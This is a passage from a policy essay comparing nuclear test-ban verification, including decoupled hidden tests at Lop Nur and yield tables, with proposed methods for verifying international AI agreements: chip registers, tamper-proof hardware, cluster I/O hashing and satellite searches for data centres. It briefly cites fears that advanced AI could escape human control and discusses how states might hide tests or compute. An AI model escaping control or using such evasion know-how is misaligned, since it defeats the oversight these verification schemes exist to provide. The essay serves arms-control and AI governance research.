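He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during working hours and in places with a history of small events, which suggests open-pit mining and other industry. The data centre's own bulletin listed only one event in the region on 22 June, of magnitude 3.87 at 10:38. It is evidently the magnitude 4.1 event that Rodgers and Bermudez took from American records and placed about 200 km from the site. Kitov considers it too strong for a hidden test.

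A computer produced Kitov's list of events, so analysts need to check it, and he does not connect any of the events with 09:18. The list is most useful for what it shows about the region's background activity. Kitov estimates that the official bulletin for this region is complete only down to about magnitude 4. It would normally miss an event of magnitude 2.75 whatever the cause, so the absence of one does not count against the American claim. But in a region with a dozen small events in one day, a signal that size could also have many innocent explanations.

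Some people have reached firmer views despite the sparse evidence. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a Washington Post report of 9 March 2026 that American intelligence agencies believe China has carried out a series of very small tests. SWP (2026), a German foreign policy institute, accepts that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but advises Berlin to take the charge seriously, because China has offered no convincing explanation and has ignored requests for openness. China has always guarded its test site closely, so its silence is weak evidence by itself. The renewed digging and building at Lop Nur in recent years is better evidence of some activity there, although the United States also runs permitted experiments in tunnels at its own former test site.

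### How large would it have been?

The formula for the Soviet site in East Kazakhstan gives a rough idea of the yield, if the rock at Lop Nur carries seismic waves about as well:

log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27, so Y is about 0.005 kt, or 5 tons

Seismologists fitted this formula to explosions hundreds or thousands of times larger, and magnitude may rise more steeply with yield for very small ones. If magnitude rose by a full unit for every tenfold increase in yield, and was still 4.45 at 1 kt, the result would be 20 tons, closer to Dando's estimate of perhaps tens of tons. Decoupling would multiply either figure.

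| Where the device exploded | Reduction factor | Yield, from 5 tons | Yield, from 20 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in hard rock | 1 | 5 tons | 20 tons |
| In a long, tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 | 25 to 50 tons | 100 to 200 tons |
| In a large round cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 110 to 220 tons | 400 to 800 tons |
| In a large round cavity in salt | 70 | 380 tons | 1,400 tons |

The factors for tunnels come from Kitov, who cites chemical explosions in limestone. The other factors come from the 2012 panel. Dando also thought a cavity could hide an explosion of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

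The range of yields is too wide to be conclusive. Ordinary chemical explosives could produce the lowest yields, and *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) notes that the United States has fired up to about 10 tons of them at its Nevada site for monitoring research. The highest would be a serious weapons test, in the class that the 2012 panel thought useful for developing new designs. To choose a row in the table, an analyst must already know that there was a cavity and what shape it had. Neither this nor whether the event was an explosion can be determined from the magnitude. The decoupling DiNanno described would explain why a test produced a small signal, but it is not evidence that a test took place.

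Specialists disagree about the rock at the site. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang points out that China conducted its earlier tests in granite and other rock. Liang's objection is stronger for the tunnels that Rodgers and Bermudez examined in images, because China has tested there before. If the event took place there, the factor of 70 probably does not apply.

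Kitov argues that in hard rock the gas would seep out through cracks and reveal the test. This is doubtful, because the network found conclusive xenon evidence from only two of North Korea's six tests. A decoupled explosion seals the surrounding rock less, so a leak would be more likely than in those tests, but nobody could rely on one.

### An inspection nobody can order

An inspection could have distinguished a cavity from a mine, or found xenon or argon in the soil. But no state can request one until the treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by 44 listed states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The number of signatories rose to 188 in 2026, but none of the nine changed its status.

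Timing would have been a problem even with the treaty in force. Radioactive argon, the longer-lasting of the two gases, has a half-life of only 35 days, so a team arriving in 2026 would find neither gas and would have to search for the cavity itself. The United States made its accusation public more than five and a half years after the event. Under a working treaty, it would have had to request an inspection within months, based on one faint signal and whatever secret intelligence it was willing to share.

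The commission practises inspections anyway. In November 2026 Floyd described to the Russian newspaper Kommersant an exercise in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Some played the inspectors, and others played the inspected state or the states that had requested the inspection. The organisers planted clues for the inspectors to find but used no nuclear material.

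The United States was studying how to detect hidden tests before it made the accusation. Rodgers and Bermudez mention several American experiments between 2021 and 2023 that used conventional explosives to learn what a small, concealed underground test looks like. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The neutrino study proposes putting detectors at test sites. Nuclear fission releases a burst of neutrinos, which pass through rock almost unhindered, so a state could use a detector near its tunnel to show that a chemical explosion or a permitted plutonium experiment had produced no nuclear yield.

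Like on-site inspection, these methods need the host's consent. Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested in 2023 that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their permitted experiments. The Arms Control Association has urged something similar since 2005, and did so again in October 2026. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to the three countries' test sites or, if the United States insists on testing, an agreement that allows monitored explosions below about 500 tons. Such an agreement would revive the idea of a threshold treaty, proposed in 1960, with a limit about forty times lower.

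## 2023 to 2026: AI verification research before any treaty

Since 2023 a small group of researchers has studied how states could check one another's compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). No treaty yet limits how powerful a state's AI systems may be, so these researchers, like the Group of Scientific Experts before 1994, are designing checks for an agreement that may never be made. They fear that advanced AI will make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, or will escape human control. They expect that rival governments may one day want limits but will refuse them unless they can detect cheating.

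### What would have to be checked

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and often months. Developers measure the computing work, or compute, in arithmetic operations. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so a common proposal is to ban runs above a certain number of operations or require states to declare them. Many proposals would still let states use models they have already trained, which is called inference.

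A verifier would need to know how many AI chips a state has, what the chips computed, and whether that work broke the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into declared and undeclared computing. For declared work, the verifier confirms that the state trained a model as it claims and that the model passes any required tests. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier confirms that the state ran nothing else in its known data centres (the buildings that house the chips) and has no hidden ones.

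Checking a declared training run is like measuring yields under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, when both sides knew where and when each explosion would happen. Looking for hidden data centres is like searching for secret tests under a total ban.

### The proposed methods

Most proposals start with the chips, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty body could register each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre, where inspectors would count the chips and cameras would monitor them. Servers at known places could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and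 timing its reply, which limits how far away it can be.

Other methods check what the chips compute. The state could keep a full record of a training run, and the verifier could repeat a few segments to see whether the results match. The repeat runs need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also see promise in limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model that answers questions in text sends out very little. If each group of 128 chips has only a slow connection to the rest, the group can run a model that answers questions but can't usefully join a large training run.

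A more ambitious idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Engineers would seal a secure processor and an AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record or restrict the chip's work, and a treaty body could later change the processor's instructions.

Baker and colleagues sort the options into six layers, each of which should be able to catch a violation on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists checks on computing power among the most promising approaches.

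### How long the methods would take

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared AI with nuclear arms control and concluded that, if states prepare, the foreseeable problems of verification would be no worse than ones that negotiators have already managed. States would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an initial, incomplete verification system whose gaps they could close quickly once they wanted to.

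Baker's evidence for the second preparation is that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The test-ban network fits this pattern because it grew out of an exchange of measurements by telex. Baker also counted that network among the systems with no known major failure, though the American accusation against China in 2026 has made that record less clear.

Baker did not estimate how long the preparations would take. Scher and Thiergart estimated the time needed to design and introduce individual methods.

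| Method | Estimated time | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, their owners and locations | under 1 year | high |
| Satellite search for data centres | under 1 year | high |
| Recognising permitted work by its power use and data traffic | under 2 years | high |
| Locating chips by timed replies | 2 to 4 years | high |
| Inspectors reading the developers' code | 1 to 2 years | medium |
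| Repeating parts of a training run | 1 to 5 years | medium |
| Data centre trusted by both sides | 1 to 6 years | medium |
| FlexHEG | 2 to 5 years | medium |
| Chips built to train only in small groups | 3 to 5 years | medium |
| Blocking the mathematical operations that training needs | 2 to 15 years | low |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic. They assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A "medium" rating means fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing technology in a year. They think adding FlexHEGs to existing chips might take one to three years, while new chips would take longer because they would have to replace much of the existing stock.

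Most of the verification methods that could be developed quickly require a state to let inspectors in, and many of those that would take longer are meant to limit what inspectors see. Scher and Thiergart therefore argue that access can often substitute for technology. American negotiators tried to make the same substitution in the early 1960s but failed.

In the 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assessed whole agreements instead of single verification methods. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere they estimated "a few years". Their scheme needs specialised verification hardware in the data centres and a shared data centre that both sides have checked. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions,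 including rapid progress in algorithms and developers who can spread one training run over many small sites.

| Study | Ready soonest | Needs more work | Time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, 2023 | Inspections adapted from nuclear treaties | Secure, private and affordable checks on chips | no estimate | States prepare in advance |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Registers, inspections, satellites | FlexHEGs, repeated training runs, trusted data centre | under 1 year to 6 years for most methods | Very strong political will |
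| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Chip features, network taps, sensors | no estimate | Substantial progress on listed research problems |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Pooling of AI resources for a shared goal | Rules on data-centre computing | a few years, up to five | Serious effort and major investment |

The four studies agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Baker wrote one and led another, Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both of the 2025 studies. Nobody has yet tested the estimates by building a complete system, and early forecasts in test-ban research, including Vela Uniform's two-year goal, were too hopeful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) supports the distinction between quick and slow methods. It rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable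 to provide continuous monitoring.

### Money and prototypes

The known funding is small. Grants for research on hardware-enabled guarantees came to $4.1 million in 2024. In 2025 Longview, a philanthropic organisation, announced another round in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, with an expected size of $2 million to $10 million. Vela Uniform spent $10 million in its first year, or more than $100 million at today's prices. Baker and colleagues list research funding among the open problems and name DARPA, the successor of the agency that ran Vela, as a possible source.

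The comparison leaves out work that companies do for their own reasons. Chip makers already build in some security features because customers want protection from hackers. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips, so it has an immediate use for ways to locate them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using export enforcement to test mechanisms that a later AI agreement could adopt. Underwater listening benefited similarly from the Navy's search for submarines. But a smuggler is an easier opponent than a state, and export enforcement does not require the United States to open its own data centres to anyone.

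Among the most concrete technical proposals is a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would have it compute a hash of the data that pass through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change and that nobody can feasibly turn back into the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner can watch the same signal to make sure that nothing else leaks out. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one with probability

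1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who falsified one record in a thousand, however large the total traffic. A seismic detection threshold likewise combines a size with a confidence level. The 96 per cent figure holds only if all the traffic goes through the device, so someone must also guard the building against hidden connections. The device would not stop a secret computation, but it would make it hard to get the results out.

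This was still a design when Cankaya and colleagues published it in 2026. They expected a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya's report on a workshop of about 40 specialists in Berkeley, describes a "tiny" field that lacks people and money. Workshop participants were planning small demonstrations from off-the-shelf parts. Cankaya was recruiting for the field and had reason to stress the shortage. According to the report, China has essentially no researchers working on AI treaty verification. Soviet seismologists, by contrast, took part in test-ban discussions from 1958.

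### What governments have asked for

Governments have started to discuss the dangers of AI but have so far asked for little that would need verification. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel can work without verification because each government chooses what to report.

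Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Such a promise would also be among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of work.

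Britain has come closest to asking for verification. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), lists the compact's subjects as including independent checks, human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use. If independent checks mean auditors examining companies, they would require much less of governments than letting a rival state examine their data centres.

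Politicians cite the lack of assurance that rivals would slow down as a reason not to slow down themselves. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Participants at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how much a proven verification system would change such views, since governments currently seem to think the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks. Political demand was stronger when test-ban experts first met in 1958, after the Soviet Union had announced a halt to its tests.

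### Computing gives off little signal

Physics determines much of what a nuclear explosion sends through the ground. Computing uses electricity and gives off heat, but these reveal little to a distant observer about what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues conclude that one state can learn little about another's computing without its cooperation. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has nothing equivalent for detecting harm in advance. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which built the American xenon instrument.

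Satellites can still find large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, researchers' standard unit. A site of that size needs an array of cooling towers, which looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

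Seismologists could often identify an explosion from the same distant records they had used to detect it. A satellite image of a data centre does not show what the chips are computing, so identifying the computation requires access to the site or its records.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips instead of searching for buildings. This approach is weakest for chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of the smallest size that satellites reliably find.

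### The rules are undecided

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit it would break. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a maximum size for a training run, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, a hidden site would reach the limits in the following times.

| Limit on one training run | With 10,000 chips | With 1,000 chips |
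|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 79 years |

Satellites would therefore be useful for enforcing the loosest limit but nearly useless for the strictest, which a site too small for them to recognise could break in a month. The gap between these limits is as large as the gap between a 150 kt threshold and a total ban on nuclear testing.

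Baker and colleagues accept that nobody has settled which technical rules would reduce the danger. They argue that much of the verification work is the same under any rule, because a verifier must always establish which models, data and code a state used. Test-ban researchers also worked for years without knowing what limit a treaty would set.

Seismologists knew that any rule would concern explosions, but AI researchers are less sure that training will remain the right thing to limit. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that developers can now add abilities to a model without a new training run by letting it compute for longer when it answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers limits on research into better algorithms. Small experiments and ideas would leave even less for a distant instrument to record than a large training run. The paper's 28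 possible methods include whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and some of the 28 are not ready for use.

### The technology changes within months

A seismic station that can detect a 1 kt explosion today will still detect one in twenty years if someone maintains it, but a limit on compute weakens with time because better algorithms produce the same capability with fewer operations. States would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring smaller sites within the rules. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held since 1997.

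Compute also grows during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both stop developing stronger models but keep adding chips, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a secret return to development succeeds. The rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. In Gan's example, cooperation can last only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the beginning. These dates depend on assumed values in a hypothetical scenario and are not forecasts.

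Researchers have several partial answers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a register tracks individual chips, so it still works when the limit falls, though covering more sites costs more. FlexHEGs could receive new rules without new hardware. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring backed by on-site inspections, modelled partly on the test-ban network, with procedures that the inspectorate revises regularly. Regular revisions would help with new technology only if the parties could agree on them as fast as AI changes. The Group of Scientific Experts, which worked by consensus, was slow to agree even on the results of its first test.

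### Private firms hold the data

Governments built the nuclear weapons and ran the test sites, so they could decide what to reveal, whereas private companies lead AI development and hold the code, training records and finished models. These companies also compete for the people who could inspect them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers.

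Seismographs outside the Soviet Union recorded its tests without revealing how its bombs worked. But verifying AI training requires evidence from inside the data centre, which may also serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. AI verification therefore starts with the problem of access to another state's territory and secrets, which stopped the test-ban talks in 1963.

Daley argues that better technology could make verification harder. A state that fears spying will restrict what it shares, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. The other side then asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. Improved AI makes the problem worse because it can extract more from the data that inspectors have already collected.

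Baker replies that states have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Methods that reveal only hashes or a yes-or-no result would reduce the risk further. Daley wants developers to specify what else these methods reveal and to test them for leaks, but considers it unproven that the methods could keep a rival state from learning more than it should.

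## What the test-ban record says about when to fund verification research

Most of the AI studies' estimates of how long verification methods will take to develop fall between a few months and six years. Test-ban research provides a rough check on these forecasts, because we know when work on its methods began and roughly when governments could use them. The table gives each method's lead time, which is the number of years from its first funding to the point where an agreement can rely on it.

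| Method | Start | Ready for use | Lead time | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting bomb debris by aircraft | 1947 | 1949 | 2 years | Fitting out aircraft |
| Telling distant explosions from earthquakes | 1959 | late 1960s | 8 to 10 years | Too few underground explosions to study |
| Seismic network of the Group of Scientific Experts | 1976 | 1995, first full-scale test | 19 years | Soviet policy, the consensus rule, slow communications |
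| Automatic xenon measurement | early 1990s | 2010, first certified system | nearly 20 years | Prototypes, then long field trials |
| The treaty's whole monitoring network | 1996 | about 90 per cent complete in 2025 | 29 years so far | Host governments' consent, money |

The periods overlap, and their starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The expert group of 1976, for example, could build on 17 years of Project Vela.

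More funding greatly shortened some of the work. Barth reports that the Defense Department raised government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Vela's first 52 standardized seismographs, the NORSAR array and the data centre in Virginia each took about two years or less to set up.

Other steps had to wait for things that research funding could not provide. Seismologists needed records of many underground explosions, most of which came only after the 1963 treaty. They also needed Soviet yield data to confirm their calibration of the Soviet test site. Xenon analysts needed running stations, which required the consent of a host country.

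Governments caused the longest wait. By Console's account, the SIPRI specialists of 1969 already had in mind a seismic network about as large as the treaty's primary network. A government that starts late can therefore catch up on building equipment if it spends enough, but it will find it much harder to catch up on calibration, background records and working relationships with the other side's scientists.

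### Did research bring about the treaties?

Verification research is worth funding early only if it affects what governments agree to. Some writers think that research makes treaties possible, others that political decisions determine whether treaties happen and research follows, and others that research and politics influence each other.

Scher and Thiergart write that effective verification could be a "catalyst for international agreements", as it has been before, and cite Toivanen's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (2017). That study concerns the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Toivanen found that the verification methods existed before verification came up in the negotiations, so they were available once the politics had changed. But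 this preparation had its effect "only after a period of latency". On this evidence, the methods were useful after the political shift but did not cause it, which is a weaker claim than "catalyst" suggests. In a thesis, *The Frontiers of Technology in Warhead Verification* (2017), Toivanen argues more broadly that verification technology shapes negotiators' arguments and strategies.

van der Vink and Paine defend the view that politics decided. They argue that by the 1980s the main obstacle to a ban was that several American administrations would not consider giving up new weapon designs. The Aerospace Corporation (2024), an American space research organisation, found a similar pattern in talks on weapons in space, where verification often took the blame although political and strategic problems had done more to stall the negotiations.

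Barth comes closest to the view that research and politics drove each other, arguing that the dispute over seismic detection shaped both the negotiations and seismology itself. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that technical evidence limits which judgments are reasonable, and politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. UNIDIR (2019), the United Nations institute for disarmament research, writes that technical solutions reached in American-Soviet treaty commissions made larger disputes politically easier to settle, and that this worked best when both sides wanted to avoid a quarrel.

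Politics explains the timing of the 1963 treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Richards and Zavales add that in 1962 fallout had risen markedly worldwide, and the United States was turning from massive retaliation to striking Soviet weapons, which reduced the need for very large warheads and therefore for atmospheric tests. The state of verification research explains more about what the treaty covered. On 13 April 1959, three months after the Hardtack data had reached the Geneva talks, Eisenhower proposed banning only "policeable tests", those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. Khrushchev rejected the idea, but the treaty he accepted four years later had much the same scope, with space added.

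The years around 1963 also fit the view that research and negotiation drove each other. The failed agreement of 1958 led to Vela, and Vela's earthquake counts helped reduce the American demand for inspections from twenty a year to seven. But research had limited influence, since the Soviet Union withdrew its own offer of inspections while the American demand was falling.

The 1970s are strong evidence against the idea that research produces treaties. By the end of the 1960s seismologists could identify most sizeable events, yet no ban followed, and the American and Soviet governments set the 1974 limit at 150 kt to suit the American weapons programme. The decade also fits poorly with the view that research and treaties drove each other, because ARPA's seismic budget shrank even while governments were negotiating a total ban.

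In 1996 the pressure for a treaty was political, but negotiators could act on it because a seismic network was already running. They also approved less developed monitoring methods, which suggests that research has to solve the hardest part of the problem before the talks but can finish the rest afterwards.

The cases suggest that politics determined when governments were willing to negotiate, while research affected how much they could include in a treaty. Nine months passed between the Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 treaty, and the talks that produced the CTBT took 31 months, so neither period was long enough to develop a method that needed eight to ten years. Three cases from a single history, dominated by the same two governments, can't prove a general rule.

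A later project shows that research can produce a verification method and still lose political support. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked out how to check plutonium from weapons behind an "information barrier", which lets inspectors confirm that the material has the expected properties without seeing the secret measurements. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, write that the project ran out of political momentum with some technical questions still open, such as how to be sure the equipment was genuine.

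### The odds of being ready

A simple calculation shows what an early start can gain. Suppose that a political opening for an agreement has the same chance p of arising each year, and that a method takes n years to develop. The chance that the opening comes before the method is ready is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an opening has a 10 per cent chance of coming each year and the method takes eight years to develop, there is a 57 per cent chance that the opening comes before the method is ready. Starting work three years later raises that chance to 69 per cent.

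| Yearly chance of an opening | Ready in 5 years | Ready in 8 years | Ready in 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 34% | 43% |
| 10% | 41% | 57% | 69% |
| 20% | 67% | 83% | 91% |

Ten per cent is a reasonable guess for the chance that a serious attempt at a total test ban begins in any given year. Such attempts began in 1958, 1963, 1977 and 1994, or about one every ten years, although another historian might count them differently.

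The calculation exaggerates the benefit, because a ready method doesn't guarantee a treaty. If verification decided the outcome in only one in four openings, a three-year delay would reduce the chance of a treaty by about 3 percentage points instead of 12. A method that is only partly ready may also be good enough, as infrasound was in 1996.

Even a 3-point gain may be worth funding when the research costs little compared with the harm an agreement would prevent. In the 1960s the United States spent less than a tenth as much on seismology for test monitoring as on nuclear testing. After the missed opening in 1963, serious talks on a total ban did not resume for 14 years, and a treaty took 33 years.

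### Reasons to wait

Early research can give opponents of an agreement reasons for delay. The best example is decoupling, a theory scientists worked out after Teller asked them for ways to evade the system agreed in Geneva. Richards and Zavales describe a cruder case from May 1960. A study sponsored by the Defense Department estimated that installing 21 control posts in the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion, which horrified Christian Herter, the Secretary of State. The plan turned out to include large American-built airfields and hired icebreakers, and officials declared the estimate invalid a few weeks later.

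But decoupling was a real possibility, and a government that signed a ban without knowing about it would have had to face it later. The damage came from the seven-year wait for the theory's first nuclear test and the lack of larger American tests afterward. Whoever pays for ideas about cheating should therefore also pay to test them. Daley proposes that both sides agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating to test, disclose who funds the work and have independent groups repeat it. For sensitive subjects, a panel that both sides trust could keep the methods secret and publish the conclusions with their uncertainties.

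Early research may also prepare for a different rule from the one governments eventually adopt. CORRTEX worked only for announced tests, so it did not help prepare for a total ban. Vela's standardized seismographs, by contrast, were useful under every treaty that governments considered, and for earthquake research too. Some abandoned designs also proved useful later. ARPA gave up on monitoring the world with a few giant arrays, but the treaty network's smaller arrays used the same methods for combining many sensors.

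Another worry is that governments will raise their standards as fast as the instruments improve. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted yield estimates uncertain by a factor of two. According to van der Vink and Paine, both administrations reasoned that the United States would notice a sustained Soviet programme of tests above the limit, and that the Soviet Union would gain little from a single undetected test. The Reagan administration considered a factor of two inadequate, although the estimates had improved. The original factor was for 90 per cent confidence, and van der Vink and Paine calculate that it would be about 2.5 at the later standard of 95 per cent.

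They blame a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether the treaties were verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. When the Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that seismic methods could match CORRTEX, administration witnesses told a House committee that the office's study was flawed. The committee asked for technical evidence and got none, and its chairman published a rebuke with the hearing record.

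The United States eased its verification demands in two periods when the president wanted a treaty. It reduced its demands for inspections between 1961 and 1963, and in the 1990s its negotiators stopped asking for standards that could not be met. Governments could make it harder to raise standards later by stating the detection level they need before research begins, which Washington refused to do in 1958. A later administration could still ignore that level, so the possibility of rising standards is the objection to early funding that the record does least to answer.

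Finally, a capability decays when nobody uses it, as infrasound did. Seismology and underwater listening lasted because earthquake researchers and the Navy needed them. A method with no users outside verification needs a small permanent budget of its own.

### Which AI research to fund before the rules are known

AI verification researchers have a large advantage over the seismologists of 1960, who had to wait for a nuclear explosion to test their methods. They can rent chips, ask one team to hide a training run and another to find it, and repeat the exercise the following week. This makes the AI studies' estimates of a few years more believable than the test-ban lead times alone would suggest. If a method takes five years to develop and a political opening for an agreement has a 10 per cent chance of occurring each year, there is a 41 per cent chance that the opening will come before the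 method is ready.

The speed of change in AI also weakens the case for an early start, because a method designed for today's chips and training techniques may be obsolete before anyone signs an agreement. The safest investments are therefore methods that would serve many possible rules. Chip registers are the most urgent, because the number of chips with no recorded owner grows every year and the records are hard to reconstruct later. Ways of checking a data centre's work without exposing its secrets would also suit almost any rule, as would a computing facility that both sides trust.

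Scher and Thiergart describe another such method, for agreements that depend on what an AI model can do. Inspectors would need to know that the model they test is the one its owner uses. A protected area inside the chip could run only software that both sides have approved and confirm that the two models are identical. They doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a powerful state, and they note that tests of what a model can do are still immature.

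They also list mechanisms whose development must start early, including tamper-proof processors attached to chips, better protection of finished models against theft, and chips that can only run trained models. Like CORRTEX, these run-only chips would help only under a particular kind of limit, in this case one on training. A funder could pay for designs and prototypes now and leave production until governments show interest in such a limit.

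### Who should do the work

One proposal is a dedicated programme at the American national laboratories. A precedent dates from 1994, when the Defense Department handed its applied seismic research to the Department of Energy, which was to run a monitoring programme at its laboratories and keep funding universities and companies through open competitions. The laboratories can handle classified material and keep specialists for decades, and one of them built the American xenon instrument. But Teller opposed a test ban while at Livermore, so a laboratory's judgment of whether a limit is verifiable may be influenced by its other work.

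*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests putting a "Designated Verification Project" inside a government programme to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The verification project would develop controls built into chips and work with other countries on standards. Its staff would presumably have access to the most advanced systems, but a verified limit might stop the main work of the organisation they belong to. The proposal separates the team that estimates risks from the people who manage them, and verification needs a similar separation.

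Research funders can have the same problem. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, the seismologist Lynn Sykes recalls resistance from very conservative people, particularly at DARPA, the agency that had paid for Vela. His papers on monitoring gradually found an audience in the 1980s, when Democrats in Congress held hearings. According to a library's description of *Silencing the Bomb*, which recounts Sykes's career, seismologists' discoveries helped bring about the treaties, but their activism also played a key role.

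The test-ban record supports dividing the research among several kinds of institution. National laboratories are well suited to studying how a state might break into a protected chip, because much of that knowledge is secret. Chip makers have to build the hardware, and universities and charities can work on methods that neither governments nor companies want yet. A body that neither develops AI nor sets policy on it should judge the results, as the Office of Technology Assessment did for seismology.

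### Whether rivals should work together

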